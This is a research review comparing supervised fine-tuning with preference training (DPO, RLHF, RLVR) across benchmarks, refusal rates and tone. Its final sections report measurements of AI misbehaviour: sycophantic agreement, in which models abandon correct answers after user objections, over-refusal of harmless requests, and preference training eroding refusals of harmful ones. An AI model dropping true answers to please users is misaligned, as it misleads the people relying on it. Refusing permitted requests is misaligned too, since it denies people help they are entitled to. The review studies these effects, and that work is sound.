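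Gekhman and colleagues tested the first half of the argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned a model on factual questions and varied the share it could not already answer. The model learned new facts more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned the new ones, it made more mistakes on questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early prevented most of these added mistakes. The experiment supports the worry about SFT on unfamiliar facts, but it does not test whether preference training would do better.

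A simple calculation shows what a reward has to do. Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering beats abstaining on average when

$$p - c\,(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 3$, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. With $c = 0$, it should always guess. Many RLVR rewards use $c = 0$, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so reinforcement learning discourages guessing only if someone designs the reward to do so.

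Human comparisons can also favor the worse answer when judging an answer is no easier than writing one. An annotator who doesn't know when Flamengo was founded may well prefer a confident date to an honest "I don't know", and Raschka lists a preference for confident answers among reviewers' biases.

SFT can avoid the problem if its examples match what the model knows. A developer can ask the model each question several times, keep the right answer where the model usually gives it, and use "I don't know" where it usually fails. Jain et al. and Son et al. have since shown that fine-tuning can teach models to decline questions they cannot answer, though both relied mainly on questions that no model with the same pretraining data could answer. Matching examples to a particular model takes more work, and the examples go out of date if the developer changes the base model.

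Later results on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, do not show a need for preference pairs either. In tests by Pan and colleagues, the Tulu 3 SFT model scored 46.8, compared with 57.1 after more SFT on the best responses and 58.0 after on-policy DPO. But a model can do well on TruthfulQA by learning to avoid popular myths, so these scores are weak evidence of whether it recognises the limits of its own knowledge.

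### What each argument requires

Only some of the arguments against pure imitation support preference training. For each argument, the table lists what imitation lacks and how a developer could supply it without asking anyone to compare responses.

| Gap in SFT | What would fill it | A source that needs no preference judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No bad examples | Negative examples | Responses that fail a check, or come from a weaker model |
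| No practice on its own text | On-policy data | The model's own responses, filtered or scored by a program |
| No use of easier judging | A reliable judge | A program, or a reward function inferred from demonstrations |
| Training to guess | Examples or rewards that fit what the model knows | "I don't know" as a target, or a penalty for wrong answers |

DPO on pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker model is still preference training, because it learns from comparisons. However, the preference labels can come from model size alone. Geng and colleagues compared these labels with GPT-4o's judgments and found that they agreed on 80.5% of pairs.

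The argument that judging is easier than writing is strongest for qualities such as tone, where a program cannot replace preferences. Even for these qualities, Raschka would add a preference stage only to fix a measured failure that preference pairs represent well, because the stage has drawbacks of its own and can make other behaviour worse.

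## Experiments with and without a preference stage

To test whether a preference stage is needed, one would train two copies of a base model, one with SFT alone and the other with SFT followed by preference training. Both would use the same prompts, responses of the same quality, and the same amount of computation. Published experiments tend to depart from this design. The copy with preference training may get more data or a stronger teacher, or the judge may rate answers higher just for being long. Any of these can produce a gain that looks like an effect of preferences.

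### InstructGPT, Zephyr and early work on generalisation

InstructGPT is still the best-known evidence that a preference stage helps. Contractors preferred the final model to the SFT model, though the reinforcement-learning stage took about twelve times as much computation as SFT.

Two other results from the project compare InstructGPT with the base model, GPT-3, so they don't separate the effect of preference training from that of SFT, which may have produced much of the improvement. As Türkoğlu recounts, contractors preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the task was to work from a supplied text, InstructGPT added information that was not in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

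The comparison with the SFT model is more relevant but unequal, because the final model had the same demonstrations plus the contractors' rankings and reinforcement learning on many more prompts. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the contractors could have improved the model by writing more demonstrations instead of ranking outputs. The choice of demonstrations mattered, since GPT-3 did worse on customers' prompts when trained on public instruction datasets than when trained on the contractors' demonstrations.

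Preference training also lowered scores on some public language tests. Mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning reduced these losses, but some remained, including on translation.

In its Zephyr project (2023), Hugging Face trained Mistral 7B with a cheaper version of the two stages, using SFT on ChatGPT-generated dialogues and then DPO on responses scored by GPT-4. The resulting model did better on chat tests than the one trained with SFT alone. DPO applied directly to the base model worked badly, which is one reason later projects treated SFT as a prerequisite.

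In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from a reward model on summarisation and instruction following. Reinforcement learning generalised better to inputs unlike the training data, but it made the responses less varied. Tests that score one response per prompt cannot detect this loss.

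### When the teacher is weaker than the judge

Zephyr learned to imitate ChatGPT, but its preference labels came from GPT-4, a stronger model. Many open models of the time had the same mismatch. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested whether this mismatch explained the gain from the preference stage.

The experiments used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of user-shared conversations, and base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek. The two-stage version used a tenth of the prompts for SFT and the rest for DPO. Each preference pair contained one response from the teacher and one from the model itself, and a critic model chose the better one. The SFT-only version used all the prompts. The small SFT share probably didn't handicap the two-stage version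 much, since Llama 7B gained little more from SFT on all the prompts than on a tenth of them.

The measure was the win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions.

| Teacher for SFT | Critic for DPO | Result on AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | None | Starting point for the comparison |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Usually more than 10 points higher |
| GPT-4 | None | As good as GPT-3.5 teaching with GPT-4 feedback, or better |
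| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Little or no better than SFT alone on GPT-4's responses |

The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. The setup favoured DPO, which trains directly on the judge's preferences, because the same model labelled the training pairs and judged the final responses, using the same prompt for both. Plain imitation of the stronger model still did as well or better.

Sharma and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the base model limits what preference training can achieve. DPO with GPT-4's feedback helped Llama 7B much less than the other models, so they swapped the preference data of Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Llama scored 45.0% with pairs built from its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's. Mistral scored 71.1% with its own pairs and 68.5% with Llama's. The swap changed each model's score by only 2.6 points, and Llama remained far behind Mistral even with the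 better pairs.

They illustrate the other explanation with a toy problem that has 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses centre on the 80th percentile of quality, and the student's on the 40th. SFT on the teacher's samples brings the student to about the teacher's level. If the student learns from comparisons between its own samples, it improves but stays well below the teacher, because the comparisons contain hardly any good responses to reinforce.

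The toy problem fits the runs with GPT-3.5 as teacher, where the best responses in the pairs were usually no better than GPT-3.5 could write. It doesn't fit the runs with GPT-4 as teacher, where every pair contained a GPT-4 response. In those runs, DPO and SFT both used good responses, and DPO still added almost nothing.

This is good evidence that a preference stage can compensate for a weak teacher, but the test covers only chat quality in short, single-turn exchanges, with no more than 512 tokens for prompt and response together in training. GPT-4's responses may also pass on some of what it learned from its own preference training. Sharma and colleagues warn against extending the result to human feedback, because people writing demonstrations at scale may produce worse answers than the ones they would prefer.

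### Tulu 3 and Olmo 3 after each stage

Two later projects released model checkpoints from every training stage. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) report scores in *Tülu 3* for three model sizes, all built on Llama 3.1. Ettinger and colleagues report them for two sizes of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers without first writing a long reasoning trace. Each cell in the table below gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

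| Model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu 3 8B | 72.8 / 81.1 / 82.4 | 12.4 / 33.5 / 34.5 | 31.5 / 42.0 / 43.7 | 69.7 / 68.7 / 69.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 82.1 / 82.6 / 83.2 | 26.3 / 49.6 / 49.8 | 53.7 / 62.3 / 63.0 | 82.6 / 84.8 / 85.0 |
| Tulu 3 405B | 82.4 / 85.0 / 86.0 | 30.4 / 49.8 / 51.4 | 63.4 / 59.9 / 67.3 | 88.0 / 88.8 / 88.6 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 81.7 / 82.0 / 85.6 | 21.8 / 43.3 / 40.9 | 65.1 / 79.6 / 87.3 | 51.0 / 69.3 / 71.2 |
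| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 87.7 / 87.3 / 88.8 | 42.2 / 69.7 / 59.8 | 74.4 / 86.6 / 93.4 | 69.0 / 82.1 / 84.0 |

Chat quality shows the clearest pattern. DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 scores of all five models by 19 to 28 points. RLVR then added less than two points to each Tulu model's score and lowered the scores of both Olmo models, with the 32B model losing nearly ten points.

On IFEval, DPO raised the smallest Tulu model's score by 8.3 points but made little difference to either Olmo model. Its effect on reasoning scores varied more. DPO raised four of the five MATH scores by 8 to 15 points and lowered the fifth. On BIG-Bench Hard, it improved the Olmo models' scores a great deal but hardly changed the Tulu models' scores.

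The table shows how results changed when each team added a stage, but not whether preference comparisons caused the change, because each stage also added new data. Tulu 3's SFT data had about 939,000 prompts, and Lambert and colleagues drew its preference data from a pool of about 425,000. That pool included roughly 65,500 instructions with added constraints of the types that IFEval tests, which they used only for DPO and RLVR. Some of the 8B model's gain on IFEval may therefore come from extra training on constraints.

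The Olmo table has a similar problem with teachers, because Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode off, wrote many of the chosen responses. In that mode, Qwen scored 84.3 on MATH, 80.4 on BIG-Bench Hard and 67.9 on AlpacaEval 2. The 32B Olmo started between 10 and 26 points behind on these tests and was within about two points of Qwen on all three after DPO. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the preference pairs passed on some of Qwen's ability, and not only which responses people like. More SFT on the chosen responses made the reasoning version of Olmo 3 worse, so imitating them may not have produced the same gains here.

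The labels "SFT" and "RLVR" also leave out part of how Olmo was trained. The Instruct models began SFT from a checkpoint that had already trained on long reasoning traces. In a trial with the 7B model, starting from that checkpoint raised the average over ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8. The last stage, RLVR, included general chat prompts as well as mathematics and code, and a language model rather than a program scored the chat responses.

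Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared the weights of released models before and after each training stage. SFT changed the weights of Olmo 3 by about 15% of their overall size, while the released DPO preference stages he examined, including those of Tulu 3 and Zephyr, changed their models' weights by roughly 0.01% to 0.1%. Relative to the size of the weight change, DPO had a much larger effect on the models' predictions than SFT did.

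That fits the idea that DPO adjusts a model that SFT has already built, though the comparison exaggerates the difference between the methods. In Shiromani's controlled runs, a change of a given size generally had less effect the farther the weights had already moved during training. When he compared SFT and DPO after they had moved a small model equally far, DPO's effect was only two to four times as large as SFT's. The measure also doesn't show whether a change is an improvement.

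### Longer answers

A judge that favours long answers can make a preference stage look better than it is. Suppose that responses $A$ and $B$ have qualities $q_A$ and $q_B$ and lengths $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$, and that the judge prefers $A$ with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(q_A - q_B + \lambda(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the judge's liking for length. If the two responses are equally good but the length term comes to 0.85, $A$ wins 70% of the time. The length-corrected score of AlpacaEval 2 estimates a term of this kind and then sets it to zero. The AlpacaEval scores in the Tulu and Olmo table have this correction, but the ones that Sharma and colleagues used do not.

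Preference pairs can also teach a model to write longer responses. Ettinger and colleagues found that the chosen responses in their data tended to be longer than the rejected responses, partly because large models write more than small ones and partly because language-model judges rate longer answers higher. For the chat and multi-turn data, they therefore kept only pairs whose two responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens.

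Correcting for length makes it unlikely that length alone explains gains of 20 points on AlpacaEval 2, but it can't remove a judge's bias toward other surface features, such as numbered lists or a confident tone.

Longer responses can help on reasoning tests, because a model that writes out more steps makes fewer mistakes. Ettinger and colleagues observed that longer responses were useful for reasoning and that MATH scores rose with length. DPO may have improved Olmo's reasoning partly by making the model show more of its working. That would be a real improvement, but SFT on fuller solutions might also provide it.

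### RLVR after SFT and after DPO

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether DPO still benefits a model that will go through RLVR anyway, which the stage table cannot show. They used the 7B reasoning version of Olmo 3, called Think, and ran 1,000 steps of RLVR from the SFT model and 1,000 from the DPO model. The table for this experiment gives the average over ten tests and four of the individual scores. ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles, AIME 2025 of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA of difficult science questions.

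| Stages | Average | IFEval | ZebraLogic | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 57.9 | 57.6 | 45.8 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 60.6 | 62.7 | 48.6 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 82.8 | 63.1 | 62.4 | 42.7 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 82.3 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 50.2 |

Training with SFT, DPO and RLVR gave the best average, 2.2 points above SFT and RLVR without DPO. But the model without DPO led by 0.5 points on IFEval and 0.2 on ZebraLogic, so DPO brought no lasting benefit on those two tests. Ettinger and colleagues write that the SFT model never overtook the DPO model after RLVR. These two scores contradict that, though the leads are too small to matter.

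Half of the 2.2-point advantage comes from two tests, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard. On the other eight, the average lead was about 1.4 points. These are single runs, and RLVR oddly lowered the SFT model's GPQA score by three points while raising the DPO model's by almost two. A repeat might well give a smaller or larger gap.

How much DPO helped depended on whether RLVR trained the same skill. On a mathematics test that RLVR targeted directly, the SFT and DPO versions finished with similar scores. On AIME 2025, the SFT version nearly caught up. On AlpacaEval, which RLVR did not improve, the DPO version kept its initial lead.

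DPO may also give RLVR more to work with. RLVR can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@$k$ is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a pass@32 of about 81%. Ettinger and colleagues found that the DPO model had a higher pass@$k$ than the SFT model on AIME problems for every $k$ they tried, up to 32. The DPO model found more solutions even though its responses were more predictable from token to token, the kind of loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues observed.

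Before training, the team removed prompts that each starting model already solved, so the two versions trained on different problems. This did not affect the comparison much, since the SFT model performed about the same when given the problems selected for the DPO model.

A more serious limitation is that the two versions did not receive the same amount of training. Both had 1,000 steps of RLVR, but one had also been through DPO. With the same total computation, the SFT version could have trained for longer, and RLVR may still have been improving both models when it stopped. When the team extended reinforcement learning for the 32B Think model, its IFBench score rose from 47.6 to 68.1. It is unclear whether a longer run from the SFT model would close the remaining gap.

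### Dividing a fixed budget

Giving each version the same number of training examples deals with one of these confounds. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) set totals of up to 20,000 examples and, for each total, varied the share used for SFT from 100% to zero, with preference pairs making up the rest. They tested summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics separately, in more than 1,000 training runs altogether, mainly with base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

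With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone was best. With larger datasets, a mixture of SFT examples and preference pairs did better, and the best mixtures were often mostly preference pairs. For summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. In mathematics, though, the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

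Skipping SFT worked poorly. Applying DPO directly to the smaller base models brought little or no improvement on any task. Larger models eventually improved at summarisation and instruction following, but only slightly at mathematics. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT first was enough to raise results on tests such as GSM8K by 15–20%.

To see why a small amount of SFT helped so much, the researchers read 50 responses to mathematics problems from each of several models. The base model often gave a one-word answer, despite instructions in the system message to reason step by step in a set format. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it reasoned in steps more often but still failed to follow the exact format. When the researchers used 1,000 of those examples for SFT instead, the model followed the format and solved far more problems.

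DPO can teach a model to prefer the better of two step-by-step solutions without making it likely to begin one, as in the earlier example about the blue sky. DPO also keeps the model close to the reference model, which may add to the problem because the reference here is a base model that tends to answer in a single word. Raghavendra and colleagues found that loosening this constraint by lowering $\beta$ helped a little with mathematics.

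Runs with the same number of examples can train on different amounts of data, because a preference pair contains two responses. A run with 2,500 demonstrations and 7,500 pairs trains on 17,500 responses, while one with 10,000 demonstrations trains on 10,000. The two kinds of example can also differ in cost. Using GPT-4o, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration and $0.0011 for each preference label. From earlier work, they estimate that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a human preference label.

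Spending most of the budget on preference labels remained better at most of the simulated price ratios. SFT was better when the budget was small or when demonstrations were much cheaper than preference labels.

The results support using preference training to reduce the amount of data needed, but the study has limits. It trained each model on a single task, so it does not show how to divide data between instruction tuning and preference training for a general chat model. GPT-4o judged summarisation and helpfulness, so those results may reflect the usual biases of model judges. Preference training used DPO or a similar method on fixed pairs, and on-policy training might have done better. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

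### SFT alone against DPO alone

Feng and Pilanci (2026) also find that DPO needs to start from an SFT model to work well. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, they propose a preference method that uses less compute and test it against SFT, DPO and ORPO on six models and four datasets. They report that DPO without prior SFT often fails to beat SFT alone in larger models.

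Their published win rates, however, are much higher for DPO than for SFT. Llama 3.1 8B trained on their dataset of tutoring conversations scored 10.9% on AlpacaEval 2 after SFT and 40.7% after DPO. In a blind survey of 107 people that used the same dataset, SFT won 16.6% of the time and DPO 28.8%. The two findings are compatible if these DPO models started from SFT models, because the scores would then measure the benefit of adding DPO to SFT.

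The SFT models were probably not hard to beat, since they had trained for only one pass over each dataset. For the tutoring pairs, Feng and Pilanci treated a tutor's first reply in a conversation as the chosen response and a later reply as the rejected one, because the first usually answers the question more directly. No one had compared the two replies for quality, so the pairs mainly taught the model to be direct.

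The paper also reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on this dataset took about 3.6 times as much computation with DPO as with SFT. This ratio is much smaller than InstructGPT's twelve, as expected, because DPO does not generate responses during training.

### The verdict for format

The case for a preference stage is weakest for format. In both sizes of Olmo 3 Think, DPO lowered the IFEval score, from 77.9 to 75.9 in the 7B model and from 83.7 to 82.3 in the 32B model. RLVR then raised the scores to 88.2 and 89.0. Neither stage did much for tool calls in the Instruct models, whose scores on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard rose by less than two points after DPO and by 0.2 after RLVR.

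The main exception is Tulu 3 8B, which gained 8.3 points, plausibly in part because its preference data included constraints. A preference stage can improve compliance when its pairs involve format constraints. But RLVR has improved compliance more reliably when a program can check the format, including in the 7B Think model that had no DPO stage.

### The verdict for chat quality

A preference stage has its largest and most consistent effect on chat quality. In all five Tulu and Olmo models, it produced gains on AlpacaEval 2 that RLVR did not come close to matching.

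SFT on better responses can produce about the same gain as DPO. When Pan and colleagues gave the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B more SFT on the best of several responses, it scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5 after the Tulu 3 project's own DPO stage. The two projects used different data, so the 2.3-point difference means little, but the result suggests that the model did not need DPO to reach this level.

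Both this result and the one from Sharma and colleagues relied on a model that had already learned from preference comparisons, so neither shows that a developer can do without them. For a developer with access to a strong chat model, the choice to add a separate preference stage therefore depends mainly on convenience and cost. A developer who has only human writers has more reason to collect preferences, as InstructGPT's developers did.

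### The verdict for reasoning

A preference stage is not needed for strong reasoning to appear, at least in mathematics. Türkoğlu reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had only rule-based rewards, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME problems during training.

It is less certain that DPO improves the final result. The best evidence is that Olmo 3 Think scored 2.2 points higher after RLVR with DPO than without it, but this compares one run of each version, and the two did not use equal computation. Before RLVR, DPO had raised the SFT model's average by 2.6 points, so most of that benefit seems to remain after RLVR. The labels in the DPO pairs came from model size alone, so whatever the model learned about reasoning from them did not depend on human preferences.

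## What later stages do to refusals and tone

Most developers keep training a model after SFT has taught it to refuse. The model may lose some of its refusals if the later stages focus on helpfulness or mathematics. Tests of chat quality and reasoning would rarely reveal this loss, because few of their prompts call for a refusal. The model's tone may also suffer, since a judge may reward a response for pleasing the user.

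### Refusals lost to general preference pairs

The clearest measurement of such a loss comes from an experiment on pretraining data. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early checkpoint of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, taken after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source: web text, differently filtered web text, writing about norms and values, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

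After that, all six copies had the same training. They went through SFT on 100,000 instructions, some of which taught refusal, and then DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general dataset in which language models supply the judgments. If $R$ is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, the *refusal erosion* is

$$E = R_{\text{SFT}} - R_{\text{DPO}}$$

The table gives it in percentage points for three versions, including a control without the extra 500 million tokens. The results are averages over three runs.

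| Extra pretraining | Refused after SFT | Lost on AdvBench | Lost on BeaverTails | Lost on XSTest | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.6% | 21.6 | 36.7 | 55.0 | 37.8 |
| Web text | 89.5% | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 | 32.2 |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 | 24.0 |

Both versions refused nearly 90% of harmful requests after SFT. After training on the UltraFeedback pairs, the web-text version refused about 57% and the safety-text version about 64%. The pairs were not designed to discourage refusals. A plausible explanation is that they reward fuller and more helpful answers, and the model learns to give such answers even to requests it should decline.

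Human preferences had the same effect. When Lu and colleagues used about 20,000 votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, the web-text version lost 9.1 points and the safety-text version lost 6.8. These losses were smaller, but the DPO run was only about a third as long, so they don't show that human votes weaken refusals less.

The safety text helped only when it came last. The average loss was about 21 points when the safety text followed the filtered web text, and about 36 when it came first. The text about norms contained more refusal phrases than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so the model probably did not simply memorise ways to refuse.

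A finished model would probably show smaller losses than these. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a checkpoint with about 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. After DPO, its web-text version still refused 85% of harmful requests on average, so its refusal rate cannot have fallen by more than 15 points. At that scale, the extra safety text made almost no difference.

A model that stops refusing a request also doesn't always give a harmful answer. A classifier's ratings of the early checkpoint's responses showed at most a weak difference in harmfulness between the web-text and safety-text versions. The safety-text version also refused more harmless requests after DPO, so it had kept a general tendency to refuse.

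### The same loss without preference pairs

Reinforcement learning without preference pairs can also reduce refusals. Lu and colleagues trained the web-text and safety-text versions after SFT with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, using a program to check the answers. Accuracy rose from near zero to 59.4% and 58.7%, respectively. The web-text version's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points, compared with 6.1 for the safety-text version. With a second arithmetic task, the drops were 18.2 and 10.5 points.

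Training on arithmetic didn't reward the models for answering harmful requests or for continuing to refuse them. The penalty for moving away from the SFT model is an average over the training prompts, so if every prompt is an arithmetic problem, a change in how the model answers dangerous requests adds nothing to the penalty. DPO has the same weakness, because its loss compares the model with the reference only on the prompts and responses in the preference data.

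Safety declined much less in Tulu 3's largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, than in the small OLMo models. Lambert and colleagues report an average over six safety tests of 87.7 after SFT, 85.5 after DPO and 86.7 after RLVR. The average over their other tests rose from 76.3 to 79.0 and then 80.0, so it did not reflect the drop in safety. The safety average could hide larger changes in individual tests that cancel out. Tulu 3 differs from the OLMo models in size, pretraining and preference data, and any of these could explain the smaller decline.

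### Later stages as a repair

Some developers use later stages to improve refusals. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes how Meta began with safety demonstrations in the SFT data. The model soon wrote safe responses that were often more detailed than the average annotator's. After a few thousand demonstrations, the team switched to preference training, with a separate reward model for safety, to teach more nuanced responses.

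The Llama 2 team then varied the amount of safety data in the preference stage while keeping the helpfulness data fixed. With more safety data, the model handled dangerous and adversarial prompts better, and its average helpfulness score held steady. It also more often refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The team did not test how much the model would have improved with more demonstrations instead, so the results show that preference training can refine refusals, but not that it is necessary for doing so.

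Preference pairs can also reduce over-refusal. In *The Art of Saying No*, Brahman and colleagues (2024) turned the contrast examples from their CoCoNot dataset into pairs, with the helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. After DPO on these pairs, a model that had been trained on refusals answered more of the harmless requests. Jain and colleagues reduced over-refusal without preference pairs, by using the contrast examples as ordinary demonstrations.

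OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to separating the stages. The method trains a reasoning model to recall written safety policies and apply them before it answers. The model first learns from examples of such reasoning during SFT. Then, during reinforcement learning, a judge model with access to the policies scores its responses. The researchers compared versions with safety data in both stages, one, or neither. Using it in both worked best, and using it in either stage alone gave intermediate results. They suggest that SFT gives the model a strong initial tendency toward safe reasoning, and that reinforcement learning then teaches it to use its reasoning more effectively.

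In that experiment, a later stage improved on SFT, but the judge applied a written policy, so the result does not show that human comparisons are needed. It does extend the case for rewards from format to refusals. A language model given the policy may be able to judge whether a refusal is appropriate, which a program cannot do.

In a more recent experiment, Google DeepMind applied Gemini's SFT data to a model that had only been pretrained. The team concluded in *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, an informal research update from 2026, that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised them, and they warn that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini. The finding is compatible with the OpenAI ablation, since SFT can supply most of a behaviour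 and a later stage can still improve it.

### One set of pairs, opposite effects

The models in the Arabic study went through DPO after SFT on the mixtures that Zbib and colleagues had selected. The preference data had 10,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 10,000 for benign ones. In the harmful pairs, the chosen response was a refusal and the rejected one was a harmful answer. In the benign pairs of the main version, the chosen response was a helpful answer and the rejected one was a refusal. The data therefore pushed the models toward more refusals of harmful prompts ($H$) and fewer of benign ones ($B$).

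No model moved in both directions. In three of them, $B$ and $H$ both fell, and in Llama 3 both rose. To see whether DPO made the models better at telling the prompts apart or only more or less willing to refuse, one can compare the two rates as log-odds:

$$S = \log\frac{H}{1-H} - \log\frac{B}{1-B}$$

$S$ is zero for a model that refuses both kinds of prompt equally often and grows as the model becomes more selective. Each cell in the table's middle columns lists $B$ then $H$, in percent, and the last column is calculated from them.

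| Model | After SFT | After DPO | $S$ before and after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 | 4.1, 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 | 3.8, 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 | 4.0, 4.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 | 3.8, 4.0 |

Qwen2.5 7B refused less often but remained equally selective. On the test set, it refused about 530 fewer benign prompts and about 36 fewer harmful ones. This change could be good for a general assistant but bad for a service that mostly receives dangerous requests. Llama 3 became slightly more selective but refused about 1,000 more benign prompts. The other two models became less selective. By contrast, the selected SFT mixtures had raised $S$ by 0.3 to 0.8 in all four models.

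It is not clear why Llama 3 went the other way. The table shows one DPO run per model, and another experiment suggests that such runs can vary widely. That experiment used a version of the data in which the benign pairs contrasted two helpful answers, so nothing in them discouraged refusal. One Llama run refused 29.5% of benign prompts and another refused 74.8%. The SFT data files for the two runs were ordered differently, but the training software reshuffled the examples, so Zbib and colleagues do not attribute the difference to the order.

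### Refusing questions that an image cannot answer

Models that take images as well as text face a related problem when a picture lacks the information a question asks for. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested 900 such questions on three existing multimodal models. It compared the unmodified models with versions trained on 10,000 examples using SFT, DPO, ORPO or SimPO. (SimPO is similar to DPO, but it uses no reference model and stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses once that gap is large enough.) The table gives the share of questions the models refused when the prompt contained no instruction about refusing.

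| Method | InternVL3 2B | InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% |
| SFT | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |

SFT and ORPO, whose loss includes the SFT loss, raised refusal the most for every model. DPO and SimPO, which have no such term, had a much smaller effect, with one exception. This fits the explanation that Manacá's DPO attempts failed because comparing two finished responses may not make a model likely to begin a refusal it seldom gives. DPO can sometimes raise refusal anyway, as it did for Qwen2.5-VL. That model already refused more often than the InternVL models, which may have helped, but they also differ in other ways.

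Models that refused more often after training did not always refuse cleanly. After SFT, up to 30.8% of the smallest model's replies combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. The figure reached 33.2% for the same model after ORPO and 24.1% for Qwen2.5-VL after DPO, while the unmodified models never exceeded 5.3%. None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, but those requests are too easy to reveal much about over-refusal on borderline requests.

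### Giving up a correct answer

Sycophancy can affect the substance of a model's answers as well as their tone. In *sycophantic agreement*, a model drops a correct answer because the user objects to it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The table gives the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

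| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 12.5% | 31.6% | 33.0% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 11.4% | 7.0% | 5.3% |

The same sequence of stages made one model much more sycophantic and the other less so. Blank and colleagues traced the difference to the models that wrote the preference pairs. For about half of Olmo's pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. On the same test, the larger Qwen model abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and the smaller one 0.6%.

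When one model $C$ writes every chosen response and another model $R$ every rejected one, the pairs teach a particular reward. Given two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ in unknown order, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2) + p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a higher reward for whatever $C$ is more likely to write than $R$. Better answers get a high reward, but so does any other habit that $C$ has and $R$ lacks. Blank and colleagues approximated the part of the reward that concerns sycophancy by $\log(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the two models' rates of giving in. For the Qwen pair, this is about 3.1. Across 15 student models with different pairs of teachers, this value explained about three-quarters of the variation in the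 students' rates of giving in.

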